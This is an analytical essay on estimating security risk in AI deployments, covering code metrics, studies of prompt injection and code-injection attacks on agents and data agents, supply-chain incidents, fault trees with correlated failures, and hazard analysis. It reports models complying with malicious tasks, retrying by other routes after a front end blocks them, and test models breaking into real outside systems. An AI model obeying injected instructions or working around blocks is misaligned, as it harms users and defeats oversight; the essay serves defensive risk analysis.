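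These studies looked for the worst files within one program. An analyst choosing between two deployments has to compare whole programs, and code size is a poor guide for that. In *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security*, Jain, Tsai and Porter (2017) plotted lines of code against reported vulnerabilities for 164 open-source applications, each with at least five years of CVE reports. Even on a logarithmic scale, size explained only about 25% of the variation. According to their fitted line, a program with ten times as much code has about two and a half times as many reported vulnerabilities. They concluded that line counts can't meaningfully rank programs whose sizes are within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, and found that cyclomatic complexity was also a weak guide. By their count, 384 papers from leading computer science conferences had nonetheless used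 lines of code as evidence about security.

Diouf, Toe and colleagues (2026) give much better figures in *Predicting Software Security Bugs Using Machine Learning and Quality Metrics*. They collected 338,442 source files from open-source projects in several programming languages. They labelled 33,294 of these files buggy because developers had changed them while fixing one of 7,685 security bugs. On the most informative metrics of size and complexity, the median buggy file scored about three times as high as the median clean file. Their best model had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.95 in a test that used older bugs to predict newer ones.

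The data explain some of this improvement. Almost 10% of the files were buggy, and high precision is easier when the target is common. If only 1.4% of files were vulnerable, as in the 2011 study, a model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 70%, which is still impressive. The labels may also favour large files, since a repair is more likely to change a long file even if the flaw was elsewhere. Diouf and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged that 94.2% of the cases were clearly security fixes, but this does not show that every changed file had contained the flaw. They also warn that size and complexity do not themselves cause security bugs. Splitting a routine in two just to lower its complexity score probably does not make it safer.

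### Crash traces as a sign of exposure

An attacker can do little with a mistake in code they can't reach, such as the installation routines that Windows keeps but never runs again after setup. Manadhata and colleagues' formal method would leave such routines out, but applying it takes expert work.

Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, used crash reports as an easier way to estimate a program's attack surface. A crashing program can save a stack trace, which lists the routines that were running at the time. If a user's action caused the crash, then users can reach those routines, including ones deep inside the program. The researchers therefore counted any code that appeared in a crash trace as part of the attack surface. On Windows 8, this selected 48.4% of the binaries, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

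The method narrowed the search much further on Firefox. Theisen's *Automated Attack Surface Approximation* reports that 8.4% of the files appeared in at least one crash trace and contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities. Only 1.6% of the files appeared in at least 140 traces, but they contained 41.4% of the vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities were about 8.6 times as common in the files from crash traces as in Firefox overall, whereas Shin and Williams' size and complexity metrics only tripled the odds. However, the two studies used different sets of files, and the crash traces missed more of the vulnerabilities.

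This is good evidence for looking at crash traces, but weaker evidence that they work because of exposure. Code that crashes has at least one mistake, so the traces pick out faulty code as well as reachable code. Theisen also notes that attackers already use crash traces to decide where to test. Some known vulnerabilities may have been found in crash-prone code because people looked there.

The record for Vista also fits the idea that exposure matters. Of its 66 vulnerabilities, attackers could exploit 46 remotely and 62 without logging in. Zimmermann and colleagues found more of the vulnerable binaries, but also got more false alarms, when they predicted vulnerabilities from the other parts of Windows each binary used. They suggest that programs with internet access rely on similar parts and so have similar vulnerabilities.

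The largest component may well not be the one most exposed to attackers. Suppose the inbox assistant's attachment reader has 300 lines of code and opens files from strangers, while the script for the monthly sales report has 5,000 lines and reads only the company's own figures. The script probably has more bugs, but an attacker would still start with the attachment reader, and the company's engineers should too.

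Knowing which code is exposed isn't enough to predict which files are vulnerable, either. When Theisen and colleagues ran a conventional prediction model only on Windows 8 code that appeared in crash traces, its precision for source files rose from 0.5 to 0.69 and its recall rose from 0.02 to 0.05, so it still missed 95% of the vulnerable files.

### Why code metrics miss a model's behaviour

An engineer could calculate the same scores for the inference code, the program that runs the inbox assistant's main model. This code loads 70 billion parameters from a file and multiplies them by numbers derived from the email. It can use one loop for all 80 layers, so a model with more layers needs no extra code.

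Cyclomatic complexity counts the decisions that programmers wrote into the code, but whether the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice depends on the model's parameters. The program goes through much the same steps either way. Retraining the model could therefore make the assistant much easier or harder to fool without changing its line count or complexity score.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested data agents, in which a language model answers questions by querying databases and running code. One part of the study ran an open-source system called DB-GPT with four different models. DB-GPT's code stayed the same, so its complexity score would have been the same each time, but code injection attacks succeeded 68% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2, 48% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 44% with Gemini 3 Flash and 16% with GPT-5.2.

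The scores can still help engineers find ordinary bugs in the software around a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes several flaws in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building and running AI models. One was a mistake in how the project built its releases, which could have let an attacker publish a malicious version. Code metrics might help find flaws like these, but they can't detect flaws in what the model learned because they measure only code.

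### Where attacks entered AI deployments

The record for AI deployments is shorter, and it is harder to turn into rates because news reports of incidents rarely include the number of similar deployments where nothing went wrong. Controlled tests give rates, but only for attacks the researchers chose. Both can still show where a problem arose, such as in the model's processing of text, the permissions of its tools, the documents it retrieves, or ordinary third-party software.

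*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) tested the first of these routes by sending malicious tasks to agents through a protocol that lets one agent give work to another. The study combined five models with three front ends, the programs that give a model its tools and assemble the text it reads. Han tried three attacks 20 times each on all 15 combinations. An AI agent judged each of the 900 results twice, and people settled the 94 cases where its two judgments differed or it could not decide.

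In 27% of attempts, the attack succeeded completely and the attacker obtained sensitive information from the machine. The model refused in 50%, and in another 14% it began the task and then stopped on its own. In the remaining 9%, the model did everything the attacker wanted, but the front end blocked it. The front end therefore stopped only a quarter of the attacks that got past the model. Han found that after a block, the model often tried another way to achieve the same effect.

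Tool permissions let a model's bad output lead to a harmful action. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 vulnerability in LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software, in which a component meant for arithmetic could run arbitrary code, which arithmetic doesn't require. An attacker who influenced the component could have used it to do anything the machine allowed.

Excessive permissions can also cause harm without an outside attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that mistakenly had internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Another scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

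Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Paubox reported that Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. The permission was wrong, but the model's behaviour also mattered, because in one of the three cases the model recognised that it had got into a real system and stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one in 47,000, but it isn't a useful failure rate without knowing how many of those runs had a working internet connection.

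Retrieval lets outsiders reach a model without contacting it directly. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents it retrieves to guide its answers. Wang and colleagues tested a similar weakness in two commercial data agents, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, by giving them misleading evidence that conflicted with legitimate data. Two such techniques succeeded 80% of the time on Databricks, and 84% and 88% on BigQuery. Databricks had blocked all but one of 150 attempts to make it take unauthorised actions, but that protection didn't extend to misleading evidence. For the inbox assistant, a false price list in the document store might be harder to stop than an instruction to delete records.

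The fourth route is through ordinary software and files from other suppliers. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package with the same name as one that PyTorch, another AI library, depended on. It collected private files from the machines that installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Loading one of these files could run an attacker's code before anyone had asked the model a question. Smith and Ingram report that such files were still appearing a year later. This kind of attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so a file containing a harmless-looking model with 70 billion parameters could still take over the machine that loads it.

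One attack can involve several of these routes. For example, a poisoned document enters through retrieval, works because the model treats it as an instruction, and does its damage through a tool. An engineer can put the first barrier at retrieval, but the model and the tool also need attention.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

The security startup Cathedral announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). The agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic was using, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). They did not need to fool Claude or obtain its parameters.

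Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some data. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

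Cathedral stresses how quickly its agents got in, and Anthropic stresses what they did not reach, but either way the agents got in through software that Anthropic uses for sales and recruitment. A diagram of Claude and its tools would probably have left that software out. Similarly, the inbox assistant's seven-part diagram shows the tool that edits the customer database but not the supplier's software that runs the database. Adding the supplier's software to the diagram would give somebody a reason to check it for flaws, though it wouldn't show that there are any.

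The 12-hour figure is harder to interpret because Cathedral sells security services and chose which result to announce, and one success doesn't show how often its agents fail. But an analyst who assumed a skilled team would need weeks to find a path through several suppliers' products should probably revise that estimate.

In a separate incident reported by Tom's Hardware, outsiders used information from a data breach to help them gain access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected users. They gained only the ability to use the model, and they did so without defeating any safeguard inside it.

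### Flaws missing from the records

Most of the software studies depend on public vulnerability reports, but companies do not always publish these for AI products. Researchers found prompt-injection flaws in AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub, and all three companies paid them rewards. GitHub paid $500 after first dismissing the finding as a known issue. None of the three assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

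A count of CVE entries would therefore miss these flaws. Automated scanners also rely on CVE numbers, so a company with an old version of one of these agents might never learn that it had a problem. The missing entries make comparisons between routes unreliable. A faulty software package is easy to record in a vulnerability database because it has a name, a version number and a fix, but a model's tendency to follow instructions in the wrong place has no obvious fixed version. As a result, third-party software may look like a larger share of the problem than it is.

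Uneven searching also distorts the record, because researchers pay more attention to popular products and to those with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws). A deployment with 20 reported flaws may be less secure than one with two, or it may have had ten times as many people testing it. The inbox assistant is a private system at one company, so its public record would be empty even if it had many flaws.

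Tests can avoid some of these problems by trying the same attacks on every system, but real attackers change their methods when something fails. Wang and colleagues fixed all their attacks in advance. Han tuned the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes rather than to maximise the success rate. Both choices make sense for comparing defences, but the resulting rates probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

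Han's results indicate how much persistence could help an attacker. Only one of the 15 combinations withstood all three attacks every time. Han also found that a model could refuse a malicious task on one attempt and accept it on another with identical input. If attacks on a combination succeed 12% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. Someone who can send the inbox assistant unlimited mail may be able to try far more than ten times.

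### The model or the system around it

To find out whether attack success depends more on the model or on the system, researchers need to change one while keeping the other fixed. Wang and colleagues did this both ways, running four models in DB-GPT and one of those models, DeepSeek-V3.2, in two other open-source systems, LAMBDA and DataInterpreter. The table gives average success rates for attacks that try to make the agent report a wrong figure and for attacks that make it waste computing time, with four techniques of each kind.

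| Comparison by Wang and colleagues | Wrong figures | Wasted computing |
|---|---|---|
| Four models in DB-GPT | 16% to 31% | 8% to 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in DB-GPT and LAMBDA | 23% to 31% | 34% to 38% |

DataInterpreter is missing from the table because it often failed to connect to the database. Because of those failures, its low averages of 4% and 5% are not evidence that it is harder to mislead. Between the two systems that worked, the choice of software made less difference than the choice of model.

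DeepSeek-V3.2 accounts for most of that spread. Across all 14 techniques in the study, attacks on it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 17% to 18% for each of the other three models. The ranking also changed with the technique, which a single robustness score for each model would hide. GPT-5.2 had the lowest attack success rate of the four for code injection but the highest, 48%, for a related attack on database queries.

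Hossain and Haldar's results point more strongly to the model, since success rates differed enormously between models given the same tools and injection tasks.

Han found that front-end software had a large effect on how often attacks succeeded. All three front ends ran the same five models, but attacks succeeded in 12% of attempts on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. With the same model and the same attack, the success rate was 35% in Hermes, 0% in OpenClaw and 100% in Claude Code. The model had complied every time in OpenClaw, so the 0% rate was entirely due to the software.

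Much of Hermes's advantage came from a short text label warning that tasks from other agents had an untrusted sender. OpenClaw's label gave only the message's source. Claude Code added no label because it doesn't support the protocol that Han used, so the comparison may be a little unfair to it. When Han replaced the warning in Hermes with more neutral wording, the success rate for one attack on one model rose from 0% to 60%. That test used only 20 attempts, and Han had picked a combination where the front ends differed sharply, so the average effect is probably smaller.

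That change would be hard to credit to the model or the software alone. The label is part of the front end, but it works only if the model has learned to respond to such warnings. Adding separate scores for the model and the software would miss this dependence. The inbox assistant's engineers would need to retest the whole assistant after replacing the model, and even after a small edit such as rewording the note that marks an email as coming from outside.

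The surrounding software has a clearer effect on how much damage a successful attack does. Wang and colleagues made 150 attempts to trigger unauthorised actions on each of the four open-source systems. Attacks succeeded most often against DB-GPT, where 41% of attempts had some effect. But DB-GPT runs generated code inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, and none of the attacks got out of it. In the other three systems, between 2.7% and 9.3% of attempts reached the host computer, the network or files that the agent had no permission to use. A company that compared only success rates would rank DB-GPT last, even though it was the only system that contained every attack.

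## Fault trees with a part that cannot be opened

The company behind the inbox assistant added a filter to catch emails that might fool the main model. It can measure how often each fails, but it needs to know how often both fail on the same email. Safety engineers have used fault trees for such problems since the early 1960s. These diagrams break an unwanted event into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note in *PFL* (2023) that the US Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both require fault trees.

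### Gates, basic events and cut sets

An analyst puts the unwanted event at the top of the tree and works down to its possible causes. A gate connects each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, the event happens only if all the causes happen, while under an OR gate, one cause is enough. A voting gate requires a minimum number of causes, such as two out of three. Each branch ends in a basic event, a failure that the analyst assigns a probability without breaking it down further.

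If the basic events are independent, the analyst can calculate the probability of the top event from the bottom up. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. At an OR gate with two causes, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts their product, because the sum double-counts the cases where both causes happen. Two causes at 1% each give 0.01% under an AND gate and 1.99% under an OR gate.

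The tree is useful even without numbers. A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. Small sets usually deserve attention first, and if a set has only one member, that single failure is enough to cause the top event.

*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) works through a fault tree for a sealed container, which can fail in two ways. In the first, a metal seal, a plug and at least two of three compression seals all fail separately. Each compression seal fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. The chance that the metal seal and the plug fail as well is about 3 in a trillion. In the second, a single cause defeats all the seals and a strip of contamination tape also fails. The chance of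 both happening is 1 in a million. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from the shared cause, and adding a fourth compression seal would make almost no difference.

### When to leave a part whole

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues define a basic event as one that needs no further refinement because the tree is already detailed enough, but the analyst still has to decide how much detail is enough. A practical rule is to leave a part whole if its failure probability can be estimated without opening it. A pump contains hundreds of pieces, but if maintenance records show that 1 in 1,000 such pumps fails to start, a separate tree for its bearings and bolts adds little. If a new pump has no records, the analyst might estimate its failure probability from its parts, because records probably exist for the bearings.

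A language model is easier to measure as a whole than in pieces. The company can run the main model on thousands of emails and count the bad outcomes, but nobody has a failure rate for one of its parameters or features. (Some researchers are trying to estimate rare failures from a model's internals, which could change this. Random faults in stored weights are a separate problem.) Fault trees also have a practical size limit. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is tractable only if a single reliability model has few interacting components and their failures interact in simple ways. A tree with 70 billion basic events would meet neither condition.

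### The inbox assistant's tree

The top event is that a malicious email does harm. For this to happen, the filter has to miss the email and the main model has to follow its instructions, so the two failures go under an AND gate. Suppose the company tests each part separately on malicious emails and finds that the filter misses 1% of them and the model follows the instructions in 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance that a given malicious email does harm is 1 in 10,000.

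Malicious text in a stored document bypasses the filter, so the attack succeeds if the model obeys the text. If the model obeys text in documents as often as text in emails, each malicious document it reads has a 1% chance of success, a hundred times the figure for email. Halving the filter's misses would reduce the email figure to 1 in 20,000 but leave the document figure unchanged.

The company could instead require a person to approve every message to a new address. For attacks that depend on such a message, this adds another event to both branches. If the person wrongly approves one bad message in ten, the chances fall to 1 in 100,000 for email and 1 in 1,000 for documents. These figures assume that the person's mistakes are independent of the model's, but a well-written fraudulent message might get past both.

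### Two parts that fail for one reason

The figure of 1 in 10,000 also assumes that the filter and the model fail for unrelated reasons. But the company built both on the same base model, so wording that gets past one may well work on the other. Suppose the model obeys half of the malicious emails that pass the filter. The chance of harm is then 1% times 50%, or 1 in 200, fifty times higher. Testing each part separately would not reveal the problem, since each could still fail on only 1% of malicious emails.

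The difference grows with repetition. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1% if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and about 39% if each has a 1 in 200 chance.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, the failure of several parts for one shared reason. An analyst can add the shared weakness to the tree as a separate basic event that causes harm without any other failure. For the inbox assistant, suppose that just under 0.5% of malicious emails exploit a weakness shared by the filter and the model, and that all their other failures are independent. Those other failures then coincide on only about 1 malicious email in 40,000. The shared weakness accounts for about 199 of every 200 harmful emails, so improving the filter in other ways would prevent very few of them.

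This also affects what counts as a component. Nicoletti and colleagues let an analyst replace part of a tree with a single event only if everything inside that part connects to the rest of the tree through that event. The filter alone doesn't meet this condition, because the shared weakness also affects the model. The filter and the model together meet it, at least for email, so the analyst can treat them as one opaque component and measure how often malicious emails get through both, but can't treat them as separate components and multiply their failure rates.

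### How often different models fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for any pair of parts. If the parts fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. The total can't exceed the failure rate of the more reliable part. In the inbox assistant's case, a joint failure rate of 1 in 200 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49.

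A possible remedy is to build the filter on a model from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether this helps, using 15 models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They tested the models on judging whether fixed statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' activations in two ways. With the first method, pairs from different model families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With the second method, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but the share was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%).

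The effect is small partly because these models made many mistakes, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. Correlation matters more when failures are rare. The table applies the formula to two parts that each fail on 1% of malicious emails, assuming that correlations measured on true-or-false statements also hold for attacks.

| Relation between the two failures | Chance of harm per malicious email | At least one success in 100 independent attempts |
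|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.26 (different families) | 1 in 374 | 23% |
| Correlation of 0.36 (same family) | 1 in 273 | 31% |
| Model obeys half of what the filter misses | 1 in 200 | 39% |
| Model obeys everything the filter misses | 1 in 100 | 63% |

Changing the filter's family would be worthwhile on these figures, but the result would still be about 27 times worse than independence.

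The company also cannot easily tell which models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did models with the same base architecture on a larger leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two, so an inventory that recorded each model's origin would have listed them as unrelated.

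With more than two filters, figures for pairs don't determine how often the whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but even the lower end of the 95% interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that combining separately measured failure rates understated how often a whole stack of safeguards failed, and that a safeguard's strength depended on the attacker.

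### How many tests a probability needs

The company can avoid the independence problem by testing the whole assistant and counting harmful outcomes, but showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. For small p the bound is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure support a claim of "below 1%" with 95% confidence, and a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs 30,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs roughly 47,000 trials to claim "below 1 in 10,000".

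Multiplying is appealing because it requires far fewer trials. With 300 clean trials of the filter and 300 of the model, an analyst could claim 1% for each and multiply to get 1 in 10,000 from 600 trials instead of 30,000. The analyst would be assuming independence instead of running the other 29,400 trials.

A program can run 30,000 emails through an assistant, but judging the results is harder. If people had to settle the same share of unclear cases as in Han's study, they would have to read about 3,100. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the trials must be a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use, run in a faithful copy of its environment. Each retest after a change to the assistant would need another 30,000 trials.

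Testing alone cannot demonstrate much lower failure rates. Commercial aircraft need a rate of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software, and that models which predict future reliability from improvement during testing could not solve this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar view the same year. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified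 "relatively modest".

Regulators still certify aircraft because engineers examine how the software works as well as testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to combine the two kinds of evidence. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n. But if engineers are 95% confident from studying the design that it has no faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. An aircraft type might need 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year, when few are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing could support that. Experience from the first year then supports the claim for the second.

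Nobody can study a large language model's design closely enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. Treating the model as a single component keeps the tree simple, but the company loses that tenfold saving and has to rely on the trials.

### Independently written programs and nuclear plants

Engineers once hoped to avoid enormous amounts of testing by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. This approach assumed that the versions would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program, written by students at two universities, on a million inputs each. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

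Several versions can still be better than one, but it is hard to know how much better. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability levels life-critical systems need, no experiment can confirm that versions fail independently, because it would have to observe failures that almost never happen.

Nuclear risk analysts deal with this by modelling software coarsely. A plant usually has several redundant channels that can trigger a shutdown, and their hardware tends to fail at different times. But channels that run the same program share its mistakes. Analysts therefore commonly enter the software as a single basic event that disables every channel running it, rather than giving each routine its own event. They usually base the event's probability partly on expert judgement.

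Nuclear plants also avoid relying on their most complicated software for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems. The first runs the plant, the second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and the third shuts it down if it exceeds them. Engineers build the first two carefully, but the safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which is conventional enough to examine thoroughly. The second system reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, and this benefit doesn't require proof that the systems are independent.

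The inbox assistant could have a last barrier of this kind if the mail tool refused to send a customer's record to any address except the one on that record. The rule would be ordinary code that engineers can read, and clever wording in an email would not change what it does. An attacker would have to find a bug in the rule or alter the stored address, so the database tool would need protection too.

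*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends this approach generally, treating learned components as "untrusted black boxes" and checking them from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is harder when the AI performs most of the system's function, because correct behaviour is then difficult to specify. For example, a rule can stop customer records from leaving the system but can't detect that a polite reply promises the wrong discount.

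### Fault trees for braking and medical scans

Some published fault trees include learned components. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) contains one for a simulated car with two neural networks. One network detects obstacles in camera images, and the other detects images unlike the training data, such as scenes in heavy rain. The car brakes if either network raises an alarm, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only if neither raises one in time. However, a false alarm from either network makes the car brake unnecessarily.

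The second network thus makes one kind of accident less likely and another more likely. Yuhas and Easwaran gave a missed obstacle three times the weight of needless braking. After they tuned the two networks together, the overall risk score fell by about two-thirds, from 0.634 to 0.210. (The paper's headline figure of 42.3% is the difference between the two scores.) The inbox assistant's filter has a similar trade-off, since a stricter filter would also hold back more genuine mail.

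The tree treats each network as a whole. It accounts for the processor they share, because one network can delay the other past its deadline. But it assumes that when both finish on time, their mistakes are independent, because the researchers trained them separately. Both sets of training images came from the same 20 video clips, so a kind of scene missing from those clips could lead both networks to make mistakes. Yuhas and Easwaran also say that treating successive images as independent is unrealistic, since the weather barely changes from one to the next.

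Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, use a fault tree whose top event is that a patient receives the wrong treatment. A wrong output from a model that analyses scans leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. They suggest that a hospital could in principle concentrate its checks on the physicians' review, however unreliable the model is. This works best if physicians examine the scan themselves before seeing the model's answer, since seeing it first may make them more likely to repeat its mistake.

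The same paper scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it happens, how serious it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. A model that lacks robustness gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, twice the next highest result. The frequency score is only 3 because Mercolli and colleagues do not expect anyone to tamper with the scans. Earlier in the paper, they show that a small, deliberate change to a liver scan made a model's outline of the liver clearly worse, even though the change was hard for a person to notice. If they had expected tampering, they would presumably have given frequency a higher score.

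### When an attacker chooses the inputs

That assumption may be reasonable inside a hospital, but the company can't make it about email from strangers. Security specialists object to fault trees for this reason. A pump's failure rate is fairly stable because nobody is searching for the conditions that break it. The model's 1% was measured on one batch of malicious emails, and a different attacker would write different ones. Someone who practised on a copy of the base model might have an email that works nearly every time. Even thirty thousand clean trials would be weak evidence of safety against that email if none of the test emails resembled it.

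The calculation for 100 attempts has the same weakness. Sending the same email 100 times does not give 100 independent attempts, because an email that fails once will probably keep failing. An attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 39% chance of succeeding.

The objection is right that no single probability describes the model's resistance to every attacker, and a risk report that gives one without describing the tests is misleading. But the cut sets don't depend on these probabilities. An attack through a stored document bypasses the filter no matter who wrote the document, and the company can act on that without knowing any probability.

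The company can also estimate the probability for a particular attacker, such as an outsider with one week, no copy of the base model and a limit of 100 emails. It could then hire people to play that role. Each trial would be a whole campaign instead of one email, so a claim of "below 1% per campaign" would need about 300 independent campaigns without a success. Few companies would pay for that, but even ten campaigns would reveal a serious weakness if several succeeded.

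With Nicoletti and colleagues' method, an analyst can ask conditional questions of a tree, or change one probability and see what follows. The two can give different answers. In the common-cause version of the inbox assistant, the model would obey 1% of malicious emails if the filter were switched off. It obeys 50% of those that pass a working filter, because a disproportionate share of them exploit the shared weakness. The method can also find the range of values for which a system meets its target. If the filter misses 1% of malicious emails, harm stays below 1 in 1,000 as long as the model obeys fewer than one in ten of those it receives. A range like this is easier to defend than a single estimate, and it gives testers a definite level to try to exceed.

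Attack trees use the same gates as fault trees, but the events at the bottom are things the attacker has to do, and estimates of the time, money or skill required replace the probabilities. At an AND gate the analyst adds up the estimates, and at an OR gate the attacker takes the option that requires the least. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list a combination of the two methods, the attack fault tree, among the extensions of fault trees.

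Suppose an attacker needs two days to find wording that passes the inbox assistant's filter, three days to find wording that the model follows, and one day to get a file into the document store. An attack by email takes five days and one through a document takes four, so the attacker uses a document. But if the wording that works on the model also passes the filter, the email attack takes only three days, and the attacker uses email instead. A common cause can therefore change the result even when the tree contains no probabilities.

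Attack trees suit an opponent who plans, but their cost estimates can go out of date quickly as attackers get better tools. The analyst also has to know what the attacker wants, since a vandal and a thief would value the same access differently.

### Hazard analysis by control structure

A third response is to ask how the system could lose control of what it does, rather than look for failed parts. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, takes this approach. It defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Those conditions include an attacker who chooses the inputs, so the analyst doesn't need to know how likely an attack is.

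The analysis has four stages, which the inbox assistant can illustrate.

1. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. If the hazard is that the assistant sends customer data to a stranger, the matching safety requirement is that it must not do so.
2. The analyst draws who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. Staff instruct the model, the model operates the mail tool, and a manager can switch the assistant off.
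3. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could result from not giving it, from giving it, from giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or from applying it for too long or too short a time. The manager might fail to switch the assistant off during a leak, or do it a day late.
4. The analyst works out why this could happen. Perhaps the mail tool keeps a log but nobody reads it, so the manager hears about the leak from a customer.

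In the last example, the log and the off switch both work as their designers intended. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure rather than a component failure, and their examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A fault tree can include such failures only if the analyst has already thought of them.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research and the agent might leak confidential code. The analysis lists 14 entities, including a user, teams of developers, a human auditor and the internet, but doesn't divide any AI model into smaller parts. A parameter count or a list of features would not have suggested one of the resulting scenarios, in which staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because of competitive pressure to finish their work.

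Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find such problems. The exercise used a scenario from a paper, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a real AI deployment. Mylius does cite some evidence from ordinary software. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, had they been discovered earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents.

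The method is qualitative, and Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. An analyst using the method on the inbox assistant would probably notice both the unread log and the shared base model. The company would still need some estimate of how often each leads to harm to decide which to fix first.

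## Experiments on parameters: corrupted weights and model size

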